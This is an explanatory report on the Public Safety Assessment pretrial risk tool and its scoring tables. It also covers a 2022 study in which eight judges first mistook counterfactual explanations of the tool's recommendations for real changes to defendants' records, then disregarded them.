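# How Judges Respond to Explanations of Pretrial Risk Scores

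## Pretrial release, risk scores and explanations

In many American courts, judges can consult a statistical risk score when deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. Researchers and regulators have proposed adding explanations to these scores so that judges can use them more carefully. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested one kind of explanation with eight sitting state judges, showing them how a tool's advice would differ if one fact about the defendant were different. At first, the judges thought the hypothetical changes were real. Once they understood that nothing about the defendant had changed, they ignored the explanations and decided as they had before seeing them.

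### The decision after an arrest

A person arrested in the United States usually appears before a judge or magistrate within twenty-four hours, excluding weekends. Lawyers often call this hearing the first appearance, according to *Pretrial Release and Pretrial Detention*. The judge or magistrate decides where the person, who is still presumed innocent, will wait while the case proceeds.

The judge has four main options, listed in the National Center for State Courts' *Pretrial Release*. The first is release on the defendant's own recognizance, meaning on a promise to return to court. The second is release with monitoring conditions, such as regular contact with a pretrial officer or an electronic tag. The third is money bail, which makes release depend on cash, property or a bond from a commercial surety. The fourth is detention without bail. The judge may use these options to make sure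 the defendant appears in court and, in most states, to protect particular people and the wider community, but not to punish. The Center advises judges to start from a presumption of release and choose the least restrictive option that serves those aims.

The federal bail statute, in the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), sets out the pretrial decision as a sequence of steps. It governs federal courts, not the state courts where the eight judges sit, but it shows the reasoning clearly. The judge must release the defendant on recognizance or an unsecured bond unless that would fail to reasonably assure appearance or would endanger someone. In that case, the judge looks for the least restrictive conditions that would be enough. The judge may order detention only if no combination of conditions would be enough, and the facts behind a finding of danger require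 clear and convincing evidence. In making these decisions, the judge weighs the offense, the strength of the evidence, and the person's history, including family ties, work, health and past attendance at court, though risk scores leave out much of this information.

State rules vary. Illinois abolished money bail under its Pretrial Fairness Act (PFA), and *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) tracks the law's effects on jail populations. Petis (2026), of the R Street Institute think tank, counts three states that have eliminated cash bail.

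Judges make pretrial release decisions quickly. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) studied four large urban courts, where staff reported hearings lasting from 30 seconds to fifteen minutes, most often five. In that time, a pretrial officer presents the risk scores, the prosecutor and public defender each summarize the evidence and propose an outcome, and the judge talks through the case and then rules.

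*Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly 70 percent of people in city and county jails are awaiting trial. The research it reviews links detention to lost jobs and housing, faster guilty pleas and longer prison sentences. Some of those studies also find that detention makes people more likely to miss court and to be arrested again, the outcomes it is supposed to prevent.

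### Risk tools and the dispute about them

A pretrial risk tool is a formula that uses facts about a defendant to estimate what might happen if they are released. The tool in the 2022 study, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and record. It produces a failure-to-appear score and a new-arrest score, each from 1 to 6, and a flag for an elevated risk of violence. A local table called the release matrix converts the two scores into recommended release conditions.

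The estimate describes a group. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, explains that a score indicates that the defendant shares traits with people who succeeded or failed at a certain rate. The score doesn't show whether this defendant will succeed or fail.

According to *The liberal dream of smart detention* (Wenzelburger, 2022), American criminal justice has used actuarial tools since the 1930s, but the push for computerized ones came in the early 2000s as part of a wider reform movement. Twelve jurisdictions had a pretrial tool at the turn of the century. Esthappan cites a 2022 count of eleven entire states and 228 other counties with one.

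The Utah Courts' *Frequently Asked Questions* on the PSA explains why the state's courts wanted it. A Utah judge making the first custody decision had only the police account of the arrest, with no criminal history. Many judges therefore used a schedule that set a bail amount for each charge, so a dangerous defendant with money could go home while a low-risk defendant without it stayed in jail. The PSA was meant to give the judge the defendant's record within a day of arrest, along with a score that would always be the same for the same facts. Supporters hoped decisions would become more consistent and depend less on money.

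Some evidence supports the use of these tools. Bechtel and colleagues cite a comparison of jail bookings before and after Lucas County, Ohio, adopted the PSA. Missed hearings and new arrests both fell, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report the accuracy of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. They use the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen defendant who went on to fail above one who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The six tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, which is a fair margin better than guessing, but they still rank many people wrongly.

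The main criticism of the tools concerns the records they use. Suppose two people break the law equally often, but one lives where the police patrol more heavily. That person will have more arrests and convictions, and so a higher score. After release, the same patrols make another arrest more likely, and that arrest seems to confirm the score. Policing often varies with the racial makeup of a neighborhood, so the scores can be racially biased even if the tool doesn't use race. *Bias in estimating predicting probabilities* makes this point about both the risk factors and the outcomes they predict.

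The issue reached a wide public through *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool distinct from the PSA. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend over two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been misclassified as higher risk. Critics replied that Black defendants more often have prior arrests, which do predict reoffending. But "reoffending" in such data usually means being caught, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that there are reliable figures on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. If they are right, checking a score against later arrests cannot show that it is unbiased. That weakens the reassurance offered by a review, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that found the accuracy of pretrial tools broadly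 similar across racial groups in most of 11 studies.

The objection probably applies more to the new-arrest score than to the failure-to-appear score, since a missed hearing depends less on where the police patrol. But *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), shows that pending charges and past convictions also count toward the failure-to-appear score, so the objection still applies to it to some extent.

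Reformers have drawn opposite conclusions about risk assessment tools. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, 119 organizations urge courts to end secured money bail and release most defendants without using a tool. Where courts keep using one, the organizations want defense counsel to be able to inspect the inputs and challenge the calculation. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* defends the tools against charges of inaccuracy, racial bias and increased detention, but argues that their benefits depend on courts using the results.

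That condition matters because the recommendation is only advice. Utah tells its judges they need not follow it. In New Orleans, the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) describes the matrix as "an additional tool" and leaves the decision to the judge. In its guidance, APPR (2022) tells courts to keep detention and financial conditions out of the matrix, so a judge who orders either has to find reasons outside the matrix.

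Judges can still take advice as an instruction. One of the eight judges told Yacoby and colleagues that trainers had asked judges to follow the PSA's recommendations so that researchers could assess the tool. A coauthor of the study who had attended the training remembered a milder message, that judges kept full discretion but nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it.

A judge can give automated advice too little weight or too much. A judge who ignores a sound recommendation loses the information it carries. Giving automated advice more weight than it deserves is called automation bias, as when a judge focuses on a score and overlooks something the defense lawyer has just said. Judges may not notice this bias, since people tend to underestimate how much algorithmic advice influences them. Explanations appealed to researchers partly as a remedy for both errors.

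### What an explanation could add

An explanation of a model's output is information about how the model got from its inputs to that output. It can take several forms, which require different things of the reader.

The fullest form of explanation is the whole formula. The PSA's factors, points and conversion tables are public. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (2025) describes how California law requires similar openness about pretrial tools, including the weight of each item. With the formula and the client's record, a defense lawyer could recalculate the score and find errors, such as a missed hearing counted from another person's file.

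A list of factor weights is narrower and quicker to read. For one defendant, it might show that two recent missed hearings account for most of the points in a high failure-to-appear score, while a pending charge adds little. With a tool as simple as the PSA, anyone can read such a list off the published tables. A more complicated model needs a separate method to estimate the weights.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the tool's output would change if one or a few inputs were different. In a bail case, it might say that the tool would have recommended fewer conditions if the defendant had missed one hearing instead of two. This describes the tool's sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when one input changes, even though it is phrased as a statement about the defendant. A judge who already knows the defendant's record learns nothing new about the defendant from it.

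Yacoby and colleagues tested explanations of single decisions, which they distinguish from openness about how an algorithm works overall. A published formula lets outsiders audit a tool, but a judge with five minutes needs information relevant to the case at hand. Counterfactual explanations looked promising for judges because they are short and because psychologists have long found that people reason about causes by imagining how things might have gone otherwise. Some legal scholars also thought these explanations might satisfy emerging rules on automated decisions. But few researchers had tested them on users, and even fewer had tested them on professionals.

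Explanations were meant to help decision-makers find errors, correct for bias and combine the model's reasoning with their own. Yacoby and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this might work in court. The PSA rates a defendant as high risk, and the explanation shows that the rating would have been low without one old felony conviction. The judge might then ask what the conviction was for and, if it was nonviolent, lower their own estimate of the risk. Since felony convictions fall disproportionately on non-white defendants, asking about the conviction could also help correct for some of the bias in the record.

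In their other scenario, the judge might trust the recommendation less if small changes to a defendant's history would change it sharply in either direction. A recommendation that barely changed would be stable, but it could still be wrong. The researchers again saw a danger that a judge might follow up on the explanation generously for a white defendant and harshly for a Black one, widening the disparity the explanation was meant to reduce.

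### An hour with an explanation, years with a score

In the 2022 study, judges' responses "over time" are their responses during one video call of about an hour. The study used the think-aloud method, in which participants say what they are thinking while they do a task. The judges worked through an average of 4.4 invented cases. In each one, they made a decision using only the PSA report, then saw the counterfactual explanation and could revise their decision. Within that hour, they went from being confused by the explanations to disregarding them.

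Other research follows courts over months or years to see how closely judges' decisions track a tool's scores. Esthappan cites Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, where judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then declined just as sharply as bureaucratic support weakened. Those judges had scores but no counterfactual explanations. The eight judges in the 2022 study already used the PSA in their own courts, but the explanations were new to them. A judge who saw such explanations every working day for a year might learn to read them quickly or might stop looking at them, and a one-hour session is too short to tell which.

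## How the Public Safety Assessment and its counterfactual explanations are calculated

The PSA is simple enough to calculate by hand, and the counterfactual explanations in the 2022 study come from repeating the calculation with one fact changed.

### From nine facts to two scores and a flag

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which paid for the PSA, published the formula in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the same points and the rules for converting them into scores. A dash in the table means a fact doesn't count toward that result.

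| Risk factor | Failure-to-appear points | New-arrest points | Violence-flag points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offense is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at the time | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
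| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed hearings in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Pending charges and recent missed hearings have the most influence, partly because they count toward both scores. The current charge has very little influence because the PSA uses only whether it is violent, and only for the violence flag. A shoplifter and a large-scale fraudster with the same age and record therefore get identical scores.

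The assessment then converts the points to scores from 1 to 6. The last two columns below show how often people with each score failed in the data used to build the tool, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019).

| Score | Failure-to-appear points | New-arrest points | Missed a hearing | Arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 | 20% | 23% |
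| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 31% | 30% |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 35% | 48% |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 | 40% | 55% |

A missed hearing counts only if the court responded with a warrant or something similar. An arrest includes a citation or summons as well as being taken into custody.

Most scores cover more than one points total, so an extra point doesn't always change the score. A defendant who goes from 5 to 6 new-arrest points keeps a score of 4, while one who goes from 6 to 7 moves up to a score of 5. The counterfactual explanations depend heavily on where these cutoffs fall.

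The violence flag appears at four points or more. In the development data, 3.9 percent of people just below the cutoff were arrested for a violent offense while awaiting trial, compared with 4.3 percent of those just above it. Even in the highest-scoring group the figure was 11.1 percent, so most flagged people were not arrested for a violent offense.

### How researchers built the tool

Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp developed the PSA for the foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, between 2011 and 2013. According to Stanford Law School, they began with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions between 2001 and 2011, and used about 750,000 of them. The defendants in the cases they used had all spent some time on release before trial, because nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have missed a hearing. The points are therefore based on people whom courts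 released in those years, and may fit others less well.

The researchers tested hundreds of possible predictors, including employment, housing, drug use and mental health. Facts that required an interview didn't improve the predictions, so the finished tool relies on age, the current charge and court records. It also scores the risk of a missed hearing separately from the risk of a new arrest. Earlier tools built on data from several jurisdictions combined the two risks into one raw score, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*.

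The points come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how each of several facts is related to a yes-or-no outcome when the others stay the same. If p is the probability of a missed hearing and x₁ to xₖ are the facts about a defendant, the model has the form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The odds of missing a hearing are p / (1 − p). Raising the constant e to the power b₁ gives the odds ratio for the first fact, the number by which the odds are multiplied when that fact is present. Lowenkamp told the Stanford group that the PSA's weights are based on these odds ratios, rounded to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in more places.

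This shortcut loses some information. Odds ratios multiply in a regression, but the PSA adds its points. A total of 6 points places the defendant in a group, and researchers calculate that group's failure rate by counting failures. The total is therefore not a probability, and 6 points doesn't mean twice the risk of 3 points.

Since the model is only a set of tables, a court could show a judge all of it on a couple of pages. The judge would also have the inputs, because APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* requires every report to list the defendant's result on each of the nine factors along with the two scores and the flag. Courts are not allowed to calculate official scores by hand, but the rule is meant to prevent arithmetic mistakes.

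### How well the scores predict

Studies of the PSA usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a defendant who failed has a higher score than one who didn't. Ties count as half and are common because there are only six possible scores.

APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment*, a research summary revised in 2021, reports AUCs from 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the place and the outcome. The lowest is for missed hearings in a study of more than 60,000 cases in Harris County, Texas. APPR's *PSA Research* lists AUCs of 0.62 for missed hearings and 0.65 for new arrests in Fulton County, Georgia, and 0.67 and 0.68, respectively, in Thurston County, Washington. APPR promotes the PSA, but outside researchers carried out most of these studies, and the results are too modest to seem promotional.

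*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts. Among defendants with a failure-to-appear score of 1, 90 percent came to court. The rate fell with each higher score, to 48.5 percent at a score of 6. The share who avoided new criminal activity fell from 92 percent at the lowest new-arrest score to about 60 percent at the highest. The researchers left four other districts out of this analysis because their jail records were poor. They also couldn't compare accuracy across racial groups, because race was missing for nearly two-thirds of the sample.

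The same score can also correspond to different levels of risk in different places. In New Mexico, about 51 percent of defendants with the highest failure-to-appear score missed court, compared with 40 percent in the development data. An AUC doesn't detect this difference because it measures only whether the tool puts people in the right order. Calibration tests check whether predicted rates match actual ones, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of risk tools report them.

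The steps on the scale don't all represent the same increase in risk. APPR describes a study in McLean County, Illinois, where missed hearings rose little between scores of 1 and 2 but much more between 3 and 5. In Kane County, also in Illinois, new-arrest rates at the top of the scale did not differ by a statistically significant amount from one score to the next. A judge who learns that one fact would move a defendant up a step still doesn't know how much more risk that step represents locally.

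### The release matrix

APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* states that the PSA doesn't make recommendations itself. They come from a release matrix, and each jurisdiction writes its own. Yacoby and colleagues explain that courts, prosecutors, public defenders and other local officials choose the matrix's contents together, based on policy goals, state law and the supervision they can afford. Two counties can therefore give the same defendant the same scores but different recommendations.

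For the study, the researchers used a matrix similar to New Jersey's and labeled its options with letters:

- **A:** release with no conditions.
- **B:** one phone contact a month and court reminders.
- **C:** one face-to-face meeting a month, with reminders and criminal history checks.
- **D:** the same, but with a meeting every two weeks.
- **E:** electronic monitoring or home detention, with weekly meetings, a curfew and home visits.
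- **F:** release not recommended, but if the judge releases the defendant anyway, a money bond and maximum conditions.

Option F conflicts with APPR's guidance to keep detention and money out of the matrix.

The next table translates the November 2024 matrix in New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) into the study's letters. The translation is this report's own, and it reproduces all the recommendations in the sample case below.

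| | New-arrest 1 | New-arrest 2 | New-arrest 3 | New-arrest 4 | New-arrest 5 | New-arrest 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure-to-appear 1** | A | A | – | – | – | – |
| **Failure-to-appear 2** | A | A | B | C | D | – |
| **Failure-to-appear 3** | – | B | B | C | D | F |
| **Failure-to-appear 4** | – | B | B | C | D | F |
| **Failure-to-appear 5** | – | C | C | D | E | F |
| **Failure-to-appear 6** | – | – | – | F | F | F |

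The dashes mark combinations that can't occur. For instance, a failure-to-appear score of 6 requires a pending charge, a prior conviction and at least two recent missed hearings. Those facts alone add at least 6 new-arrest points, so the new-arrest score can't be lower than 4.

In New Jersey, some rules about the charge override the matrix. Whatever the scores are, the recommendation is against release if the charge is murder, or if the defendant has a violence flag and a violent charge for which the law allows detention. If the charge is too minor for the law to allow detention, a recommendation equivalent to E or F drops to the equivalent of D.

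These rules change with the law. A few weeks after New Jersey's governor signed a law on certain gun offenses, Grant (2022), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, told the state's judges about changes to the framework. A defendant's recommendation can change even when the scoring formula stays the same, and any explanation of that recommendation has to change too.

### The sample defendant

Yacoby and colleagues used an invented defendant, Jay McGrath, to introduce judges to the report and the explanations. He was charged with public intoxication, a simple misdemeanor. He was born on August 15, 1996, and arrested on September 15, 2019, a month after turning 23.

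McGrath has a misdemeanor conviction and a past sentence to incarceration. He has missed at least two hearings in the past two years and at least one before that. He has no pending charge and no felony or violent conviction, and the current charge isn't violent.

On the failure-to-appear scale, he gets 4 points for the recent missed hearings, 1 for the older one and 1 for having a prior conviction. The total of 6 points converts to a score of 5. On the new-arrest scale, he gets 2 points for the recent missed hearings, 1 for the misdemeanor conviction and 2 for the incarceration. The total of 5 points converts to a score of 4. He has only 1 point toward the violence flag, too few to trigger it.

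In the matrix, McGrath's scores of 5 and 4 lead to option D, the recommendation in the study. In the development data, 35 percent of people with his failure-to-appear score missed a hearing, and 30 percent of people with his new-arrest score were arrested again. Both figures are below half, but the tool still recommends that he meet a supervising officer every two weeks.

### Finding the nearest different result

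The study takes its definition of a counterfactual explanation from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). Call the facts about the defendant x, and the system that turns them into a recommendation f. The current recommendation is y = f(x). A counterfactual is a slightly different set of facts, x′, for which the system would give a different result, y′. Yacoby and colleagues write the search for it as a minimization problem:

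argmin over x′ of d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Of all the sets of facts that would produce the result y′, the formula selects the one closest to the real facts, as measured by the distance function d. In McGrath's case, x is his nine facts and f is the PSA and the matrix combined. If y′ is option C, the formula finds the smallest change to his record that would make the recommendation C.

Someone has to decide what counts as the "smallest" change, including whether being a year younger is a bigger change than missing one more hearing. That decision determines d, and a different d can produce a different explanation. The researchers followed advice from psychology that people understand counterfactuals best when they are sparse, meaning they change few facts, and proximate, meaning the changed values stay close to the originals. For example, changing two missed hearings to one is more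 proximate than changing them to none.

For large models, finding the nearest counterfactual can take a lot of computing. The PSA makes it easy. Its nine factors allow at most 1,728 combinations of answers, by a count made here, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. The researchers went through the possible combinations for each defendant and kept those that met three conditions:

1. The facts had to be consistent with one another.
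2. The profile had to be a single edit away from the real one.
3. The final recommendation had to be different.

Each explanation listed the surviving changes in two boxes, one for less restrictive recommendations and one for more restrictive ones.

This procedure differs slightly from the formula, which starts with a chosen result and finds the smallest change to the facts that would produce it, however large that change is. The study changed only one fact and accepted any different result. A judge looking at McGrath's case therefore never learns what would lead to option A. By the calculation here, at least three facts would have to be different, for example no recent missed hearings, no older missed hearing and no past incarceration.

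The procedure also leaves some boxes empty. In one example from the study, a defendant aged 20 or younger with no record already has recommendation A, so nothing could make it less restrictive. One recent missed hearing would move it to B, and a pending charge would move it to C.

The researchers chose cases partly for their explanations. They began with 500 real cases from an Iowa county, with names removed, and narrowed them to men charged with non-violent crimes. They then picked common types of case so that judges would see some explanations that pointed only toward leniency, some only toward restriction, and some both ways. Because of this selection, the cases can't show how often a single fact would change the PSA's recommendation in an ordinary caseload.

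### Four changes to McGrath's record

McGrath's explanation lists four changes. The resulting letters come from the study, while the points and scores below were calculated for this report from the published tables. The last row shows a change that the explanation leaves out.

| McGrath's record | Failure-to-appear points and score | New-arrest points and score | Option |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 6 points, score 5 | 5 points, score 4 | D |
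| One recent missed hearing instead of two or more | 4 points, score 4 | 4 points, score 3 | B |
| No past incarceration | 6 points, score 5 | 3 points, score 3 | C |
| Aged 21 or 22 | 6 points, score 5 | 7 points, score 5 | E |
| A pending charge | 7 points, score 6 | 8 points, score 5 | F |
| A prior felony conviction | 6 points, score 5 | 6 points, score 4 | D |

Adding a felony conviction to McGrath's record changes neither score, although a felony would seem more serious than a missed hearing. The conviction raises his new-arrest total from 5 to 6 points, and both totals convert to a score of 4. His failure-to-appear total stays the same because that total counts one prior conviction the same as several, and he already has one. A defendant who started with 6 new-arrest points would have reached 7, which converts to a score of 5. The result depends on where McGrath's total falls between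 two cutoffs, so it is little guide to how felonies affect PSA scores in general.

A first violent conviction wouldn't change the recommendation from D either. It would also add one new-arrest point, and would raise his violence-flag total only to 2. The explanation therefore doesn't mention it, although many judges would want to know about a violent conviction. A judge who sees only the list of changes has to infer that any fact not listed would have had no effect.

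That inference can be wrong. Without a misdemeanor conviction, McGrath would lose one point from each total, his new-arrest score would fall to 3, and the recommendation would become C. The explanation doesn't list this change, probably because of the rule on consistency. His only convictions are for misdemeanors, so changing that factor alone would leave a record with "prior convictions" marked yes but no convictions of any kind.

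The consistency rule didn't exclude all implausible counterfactuals. Another example in the study involves a young defendant with no misdemeanor or felony convictions. According to his explanation, a past sentence to incarceration would raise his recommendation from C to D. It is hard to see how he could have received that sentence without a conviction.

The same fact can also change one defendant's recommendation but not another's. McGrath's older missed hearing has no effect on his recommendation, since 5 failure-to-appear points give the same score as 6. But Cody Decker, an invented defendant charged with trespassing, would get a less restrictive recommendation without his older missed hearing. The tool gives both men one point for the older hearing, but only Decker's point moves him over a cutoff, so judges who compared the two explanations might mistakenly think that the tool was inconsistent.

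Differences between the letters are also a poor guide to differences in risk. With one recent missed hearing instead of two, McGrath would move from D to B, and a monthly phone call would replace fortnightly meetings. In the development data, the corresponding failure rates fall only from 35 to 31 percent for missed hearings and from 30 to 23 percent for new arrests. The jump is this large mostly because of the matrix, in which local officials decided how much supervision each pair of scores should bring.

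Local rules could remove half of the explanation. If New Jersey treated McGrath's charge as too minor for detention, the changes that lead to E and F would both lead to D, the recommendation he already has. Only the two changes that lead to more lenient recommendations would remain, so it would look as if the tool could not have recommended anything harsher.

The change in age shows that a counterfactual explanation describes what the tool does and isn't a claim about cause and effect. If the police had arrested McGrath in early August, he would have been 22, and the recommendation would have been electronic monitoring or home detention. He would have had the same record and been only a few weeks younger. The PSA counts age because younger people in the development data were arrested more often. But Severson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, that found almost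 no correlation between the PSA's age factors and the outcomes they are meant to predict. In such a county, the explanation would still describe the tool correctly, but the tool would be using a factor with little bearing on risk.

### A method designed for someone else

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell developed counterfactual explanations largely for people subject to automated decisions. They were writing about European data protection law and what a company might owe someone its software had rejected. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if they had earned £5,000 more. The applicant could use this to understand the decision, challenge it if the bank had the income wrong, or apply again after a raise. The bank wouldn't have to reveal its model, which is why the paper's title refers to a closed black box.

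The PSA isn't a black box, so this last advantage matters less in a bail hearing. Some of the others are weaker too, because McGrath can't become older or undo a missed hearing before the judge rules. He could still use the explanation to challenge a mistake. If one of his two recent missed hearings belonged to someone else, his lawyer could point out that correcting the record would move the recommendation from D to B.

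Unlike McGrath and the loan applicant, the judge isn't trying to get a better result from the tool. A judge who thinks option D is too strict can order option B without any of the facts changing. The explanation can help the judge only indirectly, by showing which facts the recommendation depends on, so that the judge can ask about them or decide how far to trust the recommendation. To use it that way, the judge has to draw a conclusion about the PSA from a sentence about a hypothetical McGrath who missed only one hearing.

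## First response: judges read hypothetical changes as real ones

The eight judges at first drew conclusions about the defendant rather than the tool. When an explanation described a defendant with one missed hearing instead of two, they thought the defendant's record now showed only one.

### Two rounds of interviews

Yacoby and colleagues recruited judges directly and through referrals from other participants. Four judges from a state in the Mountain region took part in the first round, and four from a Southwestern state in the second. The judges had been on the bench for 3 to 26.5 years, with an average of 16.4.

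Each hour-long video call began with a short tutorial and three comprehension questions, followed by a survey with six invented defendants. The researchers took the charges and risk factors from the Iowa records and made up the names, races and dates. They asked the judges to balance the risk to society against the defendant's freedom, to ignore local conditions such as jail capacity, and to use only the information on the screen. Thinking aloud took time, so the judges finished an average of 4.4 of the six cases.

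For each case, the judge talked through the PSA report and chose an option from A to F. The judge then clicked a button marked "Show additional model information", which opened the counterfactual explanation below the report, and chose again. This let the researchers compare the judge's two answers. But no comparison group answered twice without seeing an explanation, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a judge changed an answer because of the explanation or would have changed it anyway.

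The page used blue boxes for facts about the defendant and the charge, and red boxes for anything the tool produced, including the explanation's two boxes.

### What the judges thought had changed

Yacoby and colleagues report that the judges almost always started by reading the hypothetical changes in an explanation as real. One judge, looking at an explanation in which a defendant had missed one hearing instead of two, remarked that the defendant now had only one and asked, "Is that what I'm looking at now?"

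Hypothetical pending charges bothered the judges most. The PSA treats every pending charge alike, so the explanation showed only that a charge of some kind would change the recommendation. But to a judge deciding a real case, pending charges for shoplifting and assault are very different. "I would want to know what the actual pending charge was," one judge said. Another compared a hypothetical missed hearing with a hypothetical pending charge and said the charge mattered more, as if both were part of the case.

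Explanations that pointed in both directions caused a different problem. Each line in the boxes was a separate scenario in which only one fact changed. The judges read the lines as updates to a single record, which couldn't become both better and worse. "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" one judge asked. Another asked whether options 1 and 2 had both changed. A third said the answers would depend on which box applied, and declared an impasse.

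These questions made sense for someone who had misread the boxes, and the contradiction at least gave the judge a reason to ask. Some cases had changes in only one direction, and a judge who misread one of those might not have noticed anything odd.

The judges may not all have made exactly the same mistake. One explained, "I was supposed to assume that one of these risk factors had changed." That judge seems to have taken the boxes as an instruction to suppose a change, while the judge who asked about the single missed hearing seems to have thought the record itself was different. Every defendant was invented, so a "real" change here means a change to the case the judge had to decide. Yacoby and colleagues report both reactions as one finding, but the distinction matters outside the study because a judge who was following what looked like a survey instruction might not make the same mistake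 in court.

### Revised decisions and the finding of no change

Yacoby and colleagues report that judges who took the hypothetical changes as real "updated their decisions based on this information". When a judge seemed to be misreading an explanation, the researchers stressed that the changes were hypothetical and illustrated how the tool worked. The judges then went back to their original decisions. One said of the answers before and after the explanation that "these should be identical". When the researchers state in their abstract that the explanations did not alter the judges' decisions, they are describing the decisions after this correction.

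The same judge couldn't remember what they had entered for earlier cases. The survey didn't let anyone return to a previous page, so judges who noticed the mistake late could take back earlier answers only by saying so. The researchers don't report how many answers changed, in which direction, or how many cases each judge completed before understanding the boxes. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how often the misreading would have changed a decision if it hadn't been corrected.

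The finding that decisions did not change applies to judges who had a researcher on the call. The researcher could hear the mistake because the judges were thinking aloud, but in a courtroom a judge would normally read the screen in silence.

### Why passing the comprehension questions wasn't enough

The judges had already correctly answered questions about McGrath's explanation. One true-or-false question asked whether the tool would consider him less risky in a hypothetical situation where he had missed only one recent hearing. Another asked whether the recommendation would have been option B if he had never been sentenced to incarceration. The correct answer was false, because the recommendation would have been option C.

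All eight judges got two of the three questions right on the first try, but half of them needed a second try at the question about incarceration. Yacoby and colleagues explain that these judges knew the recommendation would become less restrictive but had read the line above, where one missed hearing instead of two leads to option B. That mistake is believable, but the result is still weak evidence that the judges understood the boxes, because guessing would also get about half of them the right answer at first, and a second try at a true-or-false question leaves only one possible answer.

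More importantly, the questions made clear that the situation was hypothetical, so a judge only had to find the right line and read off the letter. In the main survey, the judge had to work out whether the change had happened and then decide what to do about a defendant. A judge who took every line as an update to the record could still have answered all three questions correctly. The researchers could have caught this mistake by showing the explanation and then asking how many hearings McGrath had actually missed. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Bove and colleagues that used this kind of test, checking whether users recognized counterfactual information as counterfactual.

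An experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues shows that people can understand what an explanation states without knowing what it leaves out. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation and, for each kind, asked them to judge two statements, one that the explanation supported and one that it didn't. People were better at recognizing the supported statement. Those who wrongly accepted the unsupported one were more confident than those who saw that the explanation couldn't settle it. Counterfactual explanations were harder to understand than lists of factor weights, but they misled people less.

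In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), nine people without machine learning training looked at explanations of a credit decision. All nine correctly read the counterfactual as a set of changes that together would produce a different score. Seven of them then assumed that the facts in it had mattered most to the original score, which doesn't follow. Other explanations that contained the missing information often failed to correct them, because nobody had told them why their first inference was wrong. The judges made a different mistake, about the defendant's record rather than about which facts had mattered most to the score.

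### What the coaching changed

In the first round, the researchers explained what the boxes were but not how to use them, because they wanted to see what judges would do on their own. After four judges misread the boxes, the researchers wondered whether the instructions had caused the mistake and rewrote them for the second round.

The new version began with a live presentation of McGrath's case. The researchers told the judges that the changes described hypothetical versions of the defendant, and stopped after each part to have the judge explain it back. They asked what the two boxes displayed and what the tool would recommend if McGrath had a pending charge. They also asked what it might recommend for someone close to his 23rd birthday, and whether a judge who had good reason to discount his missed hearings would depart from the recommendation. The idea was that a judge who thought a fact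 deserved little weight could look up what the tool would have recommended without it.

The second group asked more questions and understood the explanations sooner during training. All four could summarize what the boxes meant, although Yacoby and colleagues write elsewhere that "nearly all" explained them well. They still conclude that all eight judges mistook hypothetical changes for real ones. They report the two rounds together, so it isn't clear how long the coached judges made this mistake or in how many cases. The coaching probably shortened the confusion, but it didn't prevent it or lead the judges to use the explanations in their final decisions.

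Even the faster understanding may not be entirely due to the coaching. The second group came from another state, and the researchers had also removed some rating questions about fairness and reliance. With four judges in each group, individual differences could easily have contributed too.

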